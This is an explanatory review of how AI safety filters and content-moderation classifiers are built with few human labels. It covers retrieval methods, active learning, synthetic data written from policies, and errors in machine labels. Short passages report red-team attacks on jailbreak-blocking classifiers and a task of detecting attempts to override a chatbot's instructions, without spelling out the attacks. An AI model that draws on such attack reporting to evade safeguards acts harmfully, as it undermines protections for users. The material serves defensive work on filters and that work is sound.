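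Retrieval-based filters keep a library of labelled cases and look up the ones most similar to each new item. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built an early version, *Class-RAG*, at Meta by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify a prompt given the two most similar safe cases and the two most similar unsafe ones. It did badly on image prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, with an AUPRC of 0.229 (this measure summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect filter scores 1). Adding 1,691 labelled cases to the library raised the score to 0.791 without retraining the model.

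In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the final model with a vote among labelled cases. Their system, CaseLaw, summarises a social media post, keeps its most suspicious phrases word for word, and retrieves the 16 closest cases. Each case that is similar enough to the post counts as a vote for its own label. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the models.

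Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts that stir up antagonism between men and women, often through sarcasm or insinuation. Twenty expert moderators labeled the posts using four levels of risk.

| Labelled cases in the library | Average F1 across risk levels |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.3% |
| 20,000 | 78.4% |
| 40,000 | 83.8% |

The gains had not levelled off at 40,000. The mix of cases also mattered. With the same total, F1 fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and about as far when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. Even the smallest library relied on a summarising model that Lu and colleagues had trained on 100,000 annotated posts.

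### Why a few examples can work

The usual explanation for why a few labels are enough is that pretraining can leave a wide margin between harmful and harmless items, so the labels are needed only to identify which side to block. A simple way to build such a filter is to average the embeddings of the harmful and harmless examples separately, then put the boundary halfway between the two averages.

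Suppose the embeddings form two round clouds that vary in 20 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and centres 4 apart. The best possible boundary misclassifies 2.3% of items. A boundary midway between the averages of ten labelled examples from each cloud misclassifies about 4%, and using 100 from each lowers that to about 2.4%. If the centres are only 1 apart, ten examples from each give about 41% error, and no number of labels can bring it below 31% because the clouds overlap too much.

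*CG-Probes* (2026) tested a filter of this kind on questions from patients. On two of three safety scales, scores along a single direction in the embedding space, found by subtracting one class's average embedding from the other's, agreed with clinicians' judgments about as well as two open-weight language models did. A single direction was not enough on the third scale. Language models supplied the training labels, so the result supports the geometric explanation but doesn't show how few human labels would be enough.

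The earlier experiments fit this explanation too. Eighty examples worked for PaLM but failed for T5 XXL, and LionGuard 2 lost more than 20 points with a different embedding. Yoon and colleagues had to start from an image classifier trained on a large photo collection for watermarks, embedded text and broken bedrooms. But their reward models for crossed sevens and fish photos started from random weights, so some distinctions are apparently simple enough to learn from a few dozen images without a pretrained classifier.

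### Separating harm from its source

A pretrained model distinguishes texts by many features besides harm, including topic, style and source website. If all the harmful examples share one of these features, a filter can score well by detecting it instead of harm.

Sawtell and colleagues took their unsafe messages from a collection of harmful questions and their safe messages from a log of real chatbot conversations, so a classifier that only told the two datasets apart would have scored perfectly. In a second task, detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, both classes came from one dataset, and the same small model needed 55 examples instead of 15 to match GPT-4o. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues' unfamiliar test set has the same weakness, since all its safe prompts are ordinary photo captions. The 1,691 added cases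 also came from the same collections as the test prompts.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal numbers of seven language models, using one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new items from the same two datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets.

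A test of what the classifiers had learned replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of these. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the telltale phrasing, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100%. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

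These classifiers had more than a handful of labels, but they failed because each was trained on only one source of harm. A more varied set might do better. *SafetyPairs* (2025) takes another approach, editing each unsafe image into a nearly identical safe one so that a classifier can't rely on style or setting to tell them apart. Adding these safe copies to training sets with 2 to 32 examples per class improved results on held-out images, although these came from the same dataset as the originals.

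Unlabelled text doesn't solve the problem if it has the same source as the labels. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Dinută and colleagues' filter scored 0.659 with 2,000 labels but 0.585 after the semi-supervised training that had worked best on WildGuardMix.

### How harmful, how stable and how many misses

None of the features that Yoon and colleagues removed is harmful, and most are easy to recognise. Only the bedroom task needed written criteria, and it also took the most labels. The researchers did the labelling themselves. Offensive dialogue is a real moderation problem, but examples are plentiful and crowdworkers can write more. Examples of severe harm are scarcer. The patient questions behind *CG-Probes* included only 30 severe cases on two of its scales, and testing used all of them, so the severe training examples had to be synthetic.

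Results from small sets also depend on which examples are in them. Balashankar and colleagues found that prompt-tuning on five examples alone did much worse with an unlucky choice, but adding similar old examples made the choice matter little. Mozes and colleagues and Dinută and colleagues report averages over three random draws, which reveal little about how bad an unlucky draw can be. Sawtell and colleagues report the smallest set at which a classifier first beat the model it was compared with, a method that favours lucky draws. By this measure, the last layer of the smaller Llama Guard needed 15 examples to beat GPT-4o and a middle layer needed 55, although the middle layer did better in the end.

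The miss rate can't be calculated from an F1 score alone. If precision and recall are equal, PaLM's F1 of 0.77 on adversarial messages means that it missed 23% of the offensive ones. The miss rate also depends on the test material. In two tests that contain only unsafe prompts, LionGuard 2 caught every prompt in one and missed at least a quarter in the other.

Yoon and colleagues also tried the usual kind of filter, which rejects finished images that score below 0.5. For the fish photos, the reward model was trained on ten images with faces and ten without. The filter released 28.2% of the generator's images, and 32.0% of those still showed a face. Since 68.6% of all images had faces, the filter missed about 13% of them and blocked about 39% of the acceptable images. Steering with the same reward model left faces in 17.8% of images and rejected none. For the bedrooms, with about 900 labels,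 the filter missed about 25% of the broken images and blocked 18% of the good ones. Much of censored sampling's apparent success with few labels therefore comes from steering. Yoon and colleagues knew of no comparable result for language models.

The test sets also tend to contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. Half of Sawtell and colleagues' test items were unsafe. If the classifier with an F1 of 0.87 errs equally often on both classes, it misses about 13% of harmful items and blocks about 13% of harmless ones. In traffic where 1% of items are harmful, only about 6% of the items it blocked would be harmful.

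## Can choosing what to label replace labelling more?

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare kinds of harmful prompts. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%. To get 100 examples of each from random prompts, people would have to label about 250,000 for self-harm and 590,000 for hateful threats. Active learning is meant to avoid most of this work by using the current classifier to choose which unlabelled items people label next.

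### How a classifier picks the next items

The process runs in rounds. A team trains a classifier on a small starting set and uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled items. A selection rule picks a batch from the pool, people label the batch, and the team retrains the classifier on everything labelled so far. Scoring takes little compute, so the pool can be hundreds of times larger than the batch.

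The simplest rule is to label the items that a rough classifier scores highly. Suppose the classifier catches half of all self-harm prompts and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. If 500,000 prompts include 200 about self-harm, it flags 100 of those and about 5,000 others. People can then find 100 real examples by labelling about 5,100 prompts, instead of about 250,000 chosen at random. But this method finds only the examples that the rough classifier already recognises, and misses the other 100.

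Uncertainty sampling picks the items with scores closest to 0.5. If the scores are accurate, a label for such an item carries one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. A label for an item with a score of 0.99 carries only 0.08 bits, because the answer is almost certainly "harmful". But the most uncertain items may be near-copies of each other, so labelling a batch of 100 can improve the classifier little more than labelling one of them would.

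Nearest-neighbour sampling starts from a labelled item that the classifier gets wrong, such as a threat in unusual slang, and looks for unlabelled items with similar embeddings. It can find harmful items that the classifier scores low, provided that someone has already labelled a similar one.

Diversity sampling spreads the labels over the whole pool. One version, Core-Set, repeatedly picks the item farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. This finds content unlike anything labelled so far, but when harm is rare, most of the items it picks are harmless.

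### Binary search, with clean labels and noisy ones

A single cut-off on a line is the textbook example of how choosing what to label can save labels. Suppose items lie evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and everything above an unknown point is harmful. If the items to label are picked at random, the labels narrow the cut-off only to the gap between the highest item labelled harmless and the lowest labelled harmful. Shrinking that gap to ε takes about 1/ε labels.

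A learner that can choose which items get labelled starts with the middle one. If that item is harmful, so is everything above it, and the cut-off must be in the lower half. Each further label halves the remaining interval, so about log₂(1/ε) labels are enough. For ε = 1% that is seven labels instead of about 100, and for ε = 0.1%, ten instead of about 1,000. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, call savings of this kind exponential.

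Choosing what to label can still save labels when some of them are wrong at random. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the learner can collect 11 labels around each midpoint and follow the majority, which is right about 99% of the time. The seven steps of the search then take 77 labels, and all seven majorities are right with probability 92%.

Choosing what to label helps less with other kinds of noise. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy summarise an argument that Matti Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which labellers call one very common kind of item harmful with a probability of either 50% + ε or 50% − ε. Telling the two cases apart takes about 1/ε² labels, and choosing doesn't help because there is only one kind of item to ask about. Perfectly consistent labels can cause the same problem if no rule in H fits them. For example, if a filter can't distinguish quoted slurs from sincere ones,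 consistent labels on slurs have the same effect as random ones.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) extended this argument to any set of rules H with VC dimension d. If the best rule in H has error rate ν and the learner may add extra error ε, then for some arrangements of content the learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε² chosen labels, compared with dν/ε² random ones.

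In their construction, most content has an obvious label and the rest falls into d − 1 borderline kinds. With d = 21, ν = 5% and ε = 1%, the 20 borderline kinds make up 14% of the content, and each label on them has a 64% chance of being correct. Finding the right answer for one kind takes on the order of 49 labels, whether or not the learner chooses them. Choosing helps only because the learner can skip the obvious 86%, which cuts the total to about a seventh. Halving ε raises the number of labels needed per kind from 49 to 144, whereas binary search with clean labels would need one more label.

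Noise therefore matters most when the target error ε is close to or below ν. For a cut-off on a line, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) cites a result that about log(1/ε) labels still suffice as long as ε is more than 16 times ν. For much smaller targets, the saving shrinks to a factor of roughly 1/ν. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every class of rules can get a saving of this size in the main term of the bound. Earlier analyses had shown this only for some classes. The saving is large if the best rule errs on 2% of items and small if it errs on 30%.

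The example of a line also leaves out the labels needed to find any harm at all, because the learner knows from the start which end is harmful. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studied linear rules in many dimensions, for data with a bell-shaped distribution. If the rarer class makes up a share p of the content and labels can be noisy, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/p labels (2,500 at p = 0.04%), or 1/ε if that is smaller. This holds even if the learner can make up its own items to ask about. In practice, teams avoid this search by starting with harmful examples they wrote themselves or found some other way.

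### Three filters built from chosen labels

To choose items to label for OpenAI's moderation system, Markov and colleagues took part of each batch at random, part from items that scored above a threshold in some category, and part from items that scored closest to 0.5. They then used metadata to reweight the selected items. A group's weight grew with the square root of its size, so a group with 100 times as many items as another got ten times the weight.

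To test this mixture, they started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, scored 500,000 items of real traffic, chose about 2,000 of them and added these to the training set with their labels. They then repeated the procedure, choosing the items at random.

| Category | Share of random items | Share of chosen items |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
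| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |

At these rates, a chosen batch of 2,000 contains about 37 cases of self-harm and 13 hateful threats. A random batch contains about two cases of self-harm and, more often than not, no hateful threats. The models trained on chosen items did better in every category on a validation set of about 5,500 items from real traffic, with improvements of up to ten times in rare categories. But if those items were a random sample, only about five concerned self-harm, which would make the measured gains for the rarest categories very uncertain. The experiment tested the three rules only as a mixture, so it doesn't show which of them produced the gains. Markov and colleagues did not try diversity sampling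 because of the computing it would have required.

OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2, its image generator. The company started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then ran two searches for more images to label.

In one search, OpenAI tried to reduce false alarms by setting the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the harmful images and having people label what it flagged. Most of those images were harmless, so the labellers corrected many false alarms without seeing much disturbing material. This search can't find harmful images that the classifier misses.

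The other search was for harmful images that the classifier missed. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled set, and tested each version on the part it hadn't seen. This showed which known harmful images the classifier tended to miss when it hadn't trained on them. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of those images and sent the neighbours to labellers. With enough processors, a round of selection took minutes instead of hours or days.

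The finished filter removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of those images broke no rule, because OpenAI had set the threshold to avoid misses. The filter also removed images of women disproportionately. GLIDE, an earlier image generator, produced less explicit and violent content when OpenAI trained it on the filtered data. The project shows that a few hundred examples can be enough to start from. But OpenAI reports neither the final number of labels nor a comparison with random selection, so it is unclear how many labels the searches saved.

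The largest reported reduction in labelling comes from Google's work on unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. Krause and Chang (2025) describe the procedure in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels ads as "clickbait" or "benign", following a written prompt. The procedure then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, it looks for pairs of ads that are close together but have opposite labels.

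Experts then label these pairs. If there are too many to label, the procedure favours pairs that cover more of the space. This combines uncertainty sampling, which selects ads near the boundary, with diversity sampling, which spreads the selection along the whole boundary. The team retrains the model on some of the experts' labels and tests it on the rest, repeating the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

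Krause and Chang tested two small Gemini models on an easier and a harder task. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
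| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did no better with the expert labels, though it needed several hundred times fewer labels. The larger model improved a lot but stayed well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the post gives no detailed results.

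These numbers don't include the labelled ads used for testing, another 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one, and pairs of experts rated the ads. The comparison also changed several things at once. The crowd workers' labels had a kappa of only 0.59 with the experts' on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 5% of the crowdsourced examples were violations, compared with about 40% of the chosen ones. An experiment with a few hundred random ads labelled by the same experts would have shown how much the choice of ads contributed, but Krause and Chang don't report one. They report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat the crowdsourced data reliably.

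### Harm that the starting labels leave out

A classifier trained on only one kind of harm may give other kinds a score near 0. High-score sampling and uncertainty sampling will then both skip those other kinds, and each new round of labels without them will reinforce the classifier's mistake.

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) compared strategies for choosing which social media comments to label. Hate speech against a religious group made up 1.34% of the comments. The starting set had 50 harmless comments and 50 hateful comments aimed at Muslims. Over ten rounds, they used each strategy to choose another 1,000 comments to label. They then measured how much hate against other religious groups the final classifier caught, averaged over 25 runs.

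| How the 1,000 comments were chosen | Hate against other groups caught | Hate against Muslims caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random sampling. It found 69 hateful comments to label, but only 39% of them targeted the omitted groups, which accounted for 64% of the hateful comments in the pool. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that look least like the labelled ones. It found 101 hateful comments, and 94 of them targeted the omitted groups. Core-Set also looks for unfamiliar items but did much worse, and Silcock and Löwe couldn't explain why.

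None of these classifiers would make a usable filter, because fewer than one in five of the comments they flagged were hateful. Uncertainty sampling also did badly when the starting set covered all the groups, with an F1 of 0.05 against 0.13 for random sampling.

On an easier task, the gap in the starting set hardly affected the active strategies. The task was to find news about world affairs or sport, and the starting set included only world news. Every active strategy produced a classifier that caught 86% to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that sports articles are so distinctive that the classifier needed only a few labels to learn to recognise the whole group.

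Earlier results with pretrained models were more encouraging. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used photos in which 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a classifier could do well by looking only at the background. Uncertainty sampling picked out many of the rare mismatched photos and reached random sampling's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. On three other datasets, random sampling needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling. Models without pretraining gained nothing from uncertainty sampling, or did worse with it.

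The two findings are compatible. A waterbird on land has one feature of each class, which pulls the score towards 0.5. An insult aimed at Hindus may have none of the features that a classifier learned to link with harm from insults to Muslims, so its score stays low. Silcock and Löwe's classifier was also pretrained, so pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem.

Markov and colleagues included some random items, which gives every kind of harm a chance to appear, but the chance can be small. A kind that makes up 0.01% of traffic has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 random items. Even after several rounds of active learning, some of OpenAI's subcategories had hardly any examples, and the company had a language model write more for people to label.

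### Items that people label badly

Uncertain items are often borderline under the policy too, so people are more likely to disagree about them. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had people label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Pairs of labellers agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56% to 69% of those about contested ones. Errors also matter more in a small set, as Paul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) note in *Exploiting Context for Robustness to Label Noise in Active Learning*. Twenty wrong labels are 5% of a set of 400 but only 0.02% of a set of 100,000.

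Uncertainty sampling can also get stuck on such items. If labellers split evenly on a certain kind of joke, its ideal score is 0.5 however many labels it gets, so the selection rule keeps selecting jokes of that kind. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this "noise-seeking" and describes a method that avoids it by declining to classify items whose labels are split almost evenly.

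Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show how much abstaining can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that labellers call the joke harmful either 51% or 49% of the time. Finding out which takes on the order of 10,000 labels, and a wrong answer raises the error rate on those jokes by only two percentage points. If each abstention counts as 0.49 errors, abstaining is as good as the best guess, and the learner needs no labels to do it. When the learner can abstain, about log²(1/ε) labels are enough to place a cut-off on a line, whatever the noise. For a filter, abstaining could mean sending the item to a human reviewer or applying a fixed default.

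Another remedy is to spend more on each label. Few companies would pay experts to rate 100,000 ads, but Google could afford to have pairs of experts rate a few hundred. OpenAI also had people recheck labels that differed from its models' predictions.

### Why chosen labels make a poor test set

Items chosen for labelling don't represent real traffic. In OpenAI's experiment, estimating the base rate from the chosen items would have given about 40%, nearly 12 times the true figure. A miss rate measured on chosen items would also be misleading, in a direction that depends on the selection rule. High-score sampling finds mostly harm that the filter already catches, which makes the filter look better than it is. Uncertainty sampling finds the hardest cases, which makes it look worse. Krause and Chang tested their models on ads picked by the selection procedure, so their kappas apply to confusable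 ads, not ordinary ones.

The simplest solution is to keep a separate random sample for testing. Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed an alternative that makes the selection itself partly random, then weights the labelled items to correct for it. Each item has some probability of being labelled, and a labelled item counts as one divided by that probability. If uncertain items have a 50% chance and all others a 0.1% chance, each labelled item counts as two if it is uncertain and as 1,000 if it is not. On average, the weighted set then has the same make-up as the full pool.

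The correction works only if every item has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the 100 most uncertain items gives the rest no chance, so no weighting can repair the result. Large weights also make the estimates unstable, since a single harmful item from the second group adds 1,000 to the estimated total. Avoiding very small probabilities limits how many labels the method can save. On five standard datasets, Beygelzimer and colleagues still labelled between 40% and 82% of the training items. On the spam dataset, they labelled 44% and got an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 8.9% with all the labels.

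### When random sampling does as well

Two studies from 2026 found little benefit from active learning. One of them, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied a related problem, training language models on pairs of responses where one is better than the other. Choosing which pairs to use gave little or no improvement over picking them at random. The paper attributes this to how much the models had learned in pretraining and to the richness of the pool of responses. It tested only one selection method.

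Hakimi and colleagues' study is closer to safety filtering. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, choosing them by uncertainty sampling, by one of two diversity-based strategies, or by picking comments on which slightly different versions of the classifier disagreed. They repeated this with four pretrained models and ten random starts for each. No strategy reliably beat random sampling, whether the labels came from people or from language models.

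Uncertainty sampling came closest to replacing more labelling. With human labels, its average F1 across the four models was 0.707, compared with 0.691 for random sampling and 0.732 for training on all 3,800 human labels. F1 here is the average of the scores for hostile and other comments. With labels from GPT-5.2, random sampling scored higher than uncertainty sampling on one of the four models (0.703 compared with 0.677).

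The pool in this study was already rich in hostile comments before active learning began. Hakimi and colleagues had collected 277,902 comments and used a language model to keep only the 25,974 that discussed immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 of these as hostile, or about 22%. It found none in a sample of 500 comments that the topic filter had discarded, so hostile comments probably made up about 2% of the original collection. The topic filter had therefore raised their share roughly elevenfold, almost as much as OpenAI's selection rules raised the share of undesired content.

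## Can written rules and machine-made labels replace human ones?

With active learning, people still have to label hundreds or thousands of items. Many filters from 2025 and 2026 are trained with few or no human labels, using a written policy instead. Some developers have a language model write examples that obey or break the policy, then train a classifier on them. Others build a filter that takes the policy as part of its input, so the rules can change without retraining.

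### Training on examples written from a policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains filters on synthetic examples to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories. In the chemistry version, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Each label follows from what the model was told to write, so nobody has to judge the finished text. The developers then remove examples in which the model refused, multiply the rest by translating, rewording and disguising them, and add a pool of harmless text from outside contractors.

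The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. To reduce this, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and varied the examples more. A new version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. In a test with unfamiliar attacks, fewer than 5% got a harmful answer, compared with 86% without the filters. The lower rate reflects both the filters and the generator, which refuses some attacks itself.

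*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A linear classifier checks every conversation, using numbers that the generator computes anyway, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so its false alarm rate can't be much above that. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. The linear classifier did about equally well with labels from the synthetic pipeline as with those from another trained filter. Training it on more than about a quarter of the examples didn't improve it.

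The company Astroware used a similar process for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a pair of filters that anyone can download. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic in similar words. One pair might be a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question about accelerants. The pairs are meant to stop the filters from relying on alarming vocabulary. The full dataset has 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages, about 35% of them harmful.

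The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones on seven public English benchmarks. Its developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels. Four of the seven benchmarks come from collections that also supplied real prompts as style examples for the synthetic ones, so the filter may do worse on less familiar material.

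Neither company eliminated human work. People still have to write the rules and revise them when the filter blocks too much. Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack its first version, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. HaloGuard's developers wrote extra examples by hand to correct particular failures, and its style models came partly from datasets that people had labelled.

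### Filters that read the policy

The filter in *CoPE* is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a text, and outputs 1 if the text falls under the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Its developers trained it on policies that contradict each other, which kept it from relying on general ideas of what is objectionable.

For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. For some kinds they also made small changes to each variant, such as removing one group from a hate speech policy's list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies for a single kind of harm, each with its own labels for the same texts. If half the policies ban a text and half allow it, a model that ignores the policy is right about that text only half the time.

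The method needs a lot of labels, since 1,000 texts and 20 policies make 20,000 combinations. The developers got most of them from a procedure they call Binocular Labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewords it as much as possible without changing its meaning.
2. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 labels the same texts under both wordings.
3. People review only the texts that got two different labels, and keep the label that fits the original policy better.
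4. They clarify the policy and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

If a change of wording alone changes a text's label, the policy is probably unclear at that point, so people's time is most useful there. Texts whose labels match go into the training set without human review.

On its developers' hate speech test, CoPE missed 7% of violations, and 89% of the texts it flagged were violations (its precision). GPT-4o missed 22%, with a precision of 97%. CoPE did worse on harassment, missing 22% with a precision of 69%. The developers report no false alarm rates. On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset from other researchers, CoPE missed 12%, with a precision of 80%. Its scores may be lower there because the Ethos labels follow a different policy, or because CoPE shares errors with the tool that labelled the developers' test set, which would raise its scores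 on that test.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) turns each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The filter has 3 billion parameters and calculates its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It learned from 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million came from existing labelled datasets, so it still depends heavily on earlier labelling. There were fewer distinct texts than samples because the developers paired the same text with many questions.

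A language model produced another 4.4 million samples by rewriting safe texts to violate one category but not a neighbouring one. In a test with unfamiliar categories, adding these samples reduced the share of violations the filter missed from 54% to 5%, but also lowered precision from 91% to 76%. The final version, which combines several trained models, reached an F1 of 91.3% on a similar test.

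OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy as input, but it is slower because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The version with 20 billion parameters scored 94.1% on the same test and tied with Shieldstral at 84.9% across ordinary text benchmarks. A team that adopts it has to write a policy but doesn't need any training labels. Language models wrote and checked the test with unfamiliar categories, so it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

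Shieldstral did much worse when other researchers tested it on real posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave it the rules of the social network Bluesky and a random sample of posts, 2.7% of them harmful. It caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, including about a third of the harmless ones. A general-purpose model from the same family caught 88% of the harmful posts and flagged 10% of all posts. Shieldstral may have done worse because it was trained on single questions, while Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long.

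### Instructions compared with examples

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models moderate better with written instructions or with labelled examples. They gave each model either Bluesky's full policy or about 100 example posts, ten for each type of violation and ten safe ones. The most typical posts of each type made the best examples. The results are for the same random sample of posts.

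| Model | Guidance | Harmful posts missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 33% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 33% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 33% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 8% | 31% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 42% | 31% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 12% | 27% | 0.42 |

The F1 scores barely differ, and the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. Two of the three models missed far fewer harmful posts with examples but raised more false alarms. Compared with using the policy, using examples made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and Gemini 3.5 about 2.7 times as expensive.

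When the policy gave only a short description of each type of violation, the models flagged too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number. Choosing examples similar to the post being judged worked badly, also because the models flagged too many posts. Except for the ten safe posts, all the examples came from posts that Bluesky had labelled, so even a harmless post came with dozens of similar violations.

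The comparison put examples at some disadvantage, because their labels came from Bluesky's own moderation system. The researchers judged that about 16% of the posts it had labelled were harmless. The examples also appeared only in the models' prompts. The study therefore shows that a detailed policy can replace a hundred imperfect examples in a prompt, but not that it can replace thousands of training labels.

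### Errors that repeat

When a language model supplies the labels, its errors replace those of human labellers. People make some errors because they are tired or careless, and different people often get different items wrong. A model that misinterprets a rule tends to apply it wrongly to every similar item, which produces systematic noise.

HaloGuard's developers found several errors made by the language models they used to prepare their dataset. One model checked whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for several African languages. Another model, asked to translate a prompt into Swahili, refused in Swahili, and the refusal entered the dataset as a harmless prompt. Markov and colleagues found that noisy synthetic data could make a filter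 worse.

Synthetic data can also cause a filter to make errors when every label is correct. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and it learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers then added harmless translations, but the smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages. The developers blame thin coverage of the Indian languages.

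Comparing two sets of machine labels is a good way to catch random errors, but not misunderstandings that affect both sets. Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts under two wordings of a hate speech policy, as in Binocular Labeling. It mistakes news reports that quote slurs for hate speech, so it mislabels all 500 of them under both wordings. On each of the other 9,500 texts, it has a 3% chance of a random error under each wording.

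About 553 texts then get two different labels. If people correct all of these, only about nine of the 285 slips in the original labels remain, but all 500 news reports keep their wrong labels because nobody looks at them. The two sets of labels agree on 94% of texts, so the policy seems clear.

A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to get harmful answers. Two fine-tuned language models had more similar scores than one such model and the linear classifier did, and combining the two language models improved results much less than combining one with the linear classifier. Even combining very different classifiers can't correct an error in the labels they all trained on.

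Automatic cleaning can reinforce a filter's errors when the checking model makes the same ones. Calvi and colleagues had a language model check the labels in existing datasets and removed the items where it disagreed. This removes many wrong labels, but if the model doesn't recognise a coded slur that a human labelled correctly, it also removes an example that could have taught the filter what the slur means.

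### When machine labels are better than human ones

Human labels can be poor too. In Krause and Chang's ad experiments, the crowd's labels agreed only moderately with the experts'. A language model with clear instructions can agree with experts more closely, and its labels don't depend on which worker gets the item.

Google's filter for offensive search ads is evidence for machine labels. It looks for ads that are inappropriate for a particular search, such as one for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for dresses for eight-year-olds. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier classifier, trained directly on human labels, suffered from disagreements between raters and a shortage of offensive examples. Larger versions often just became more confident in their mistakes.

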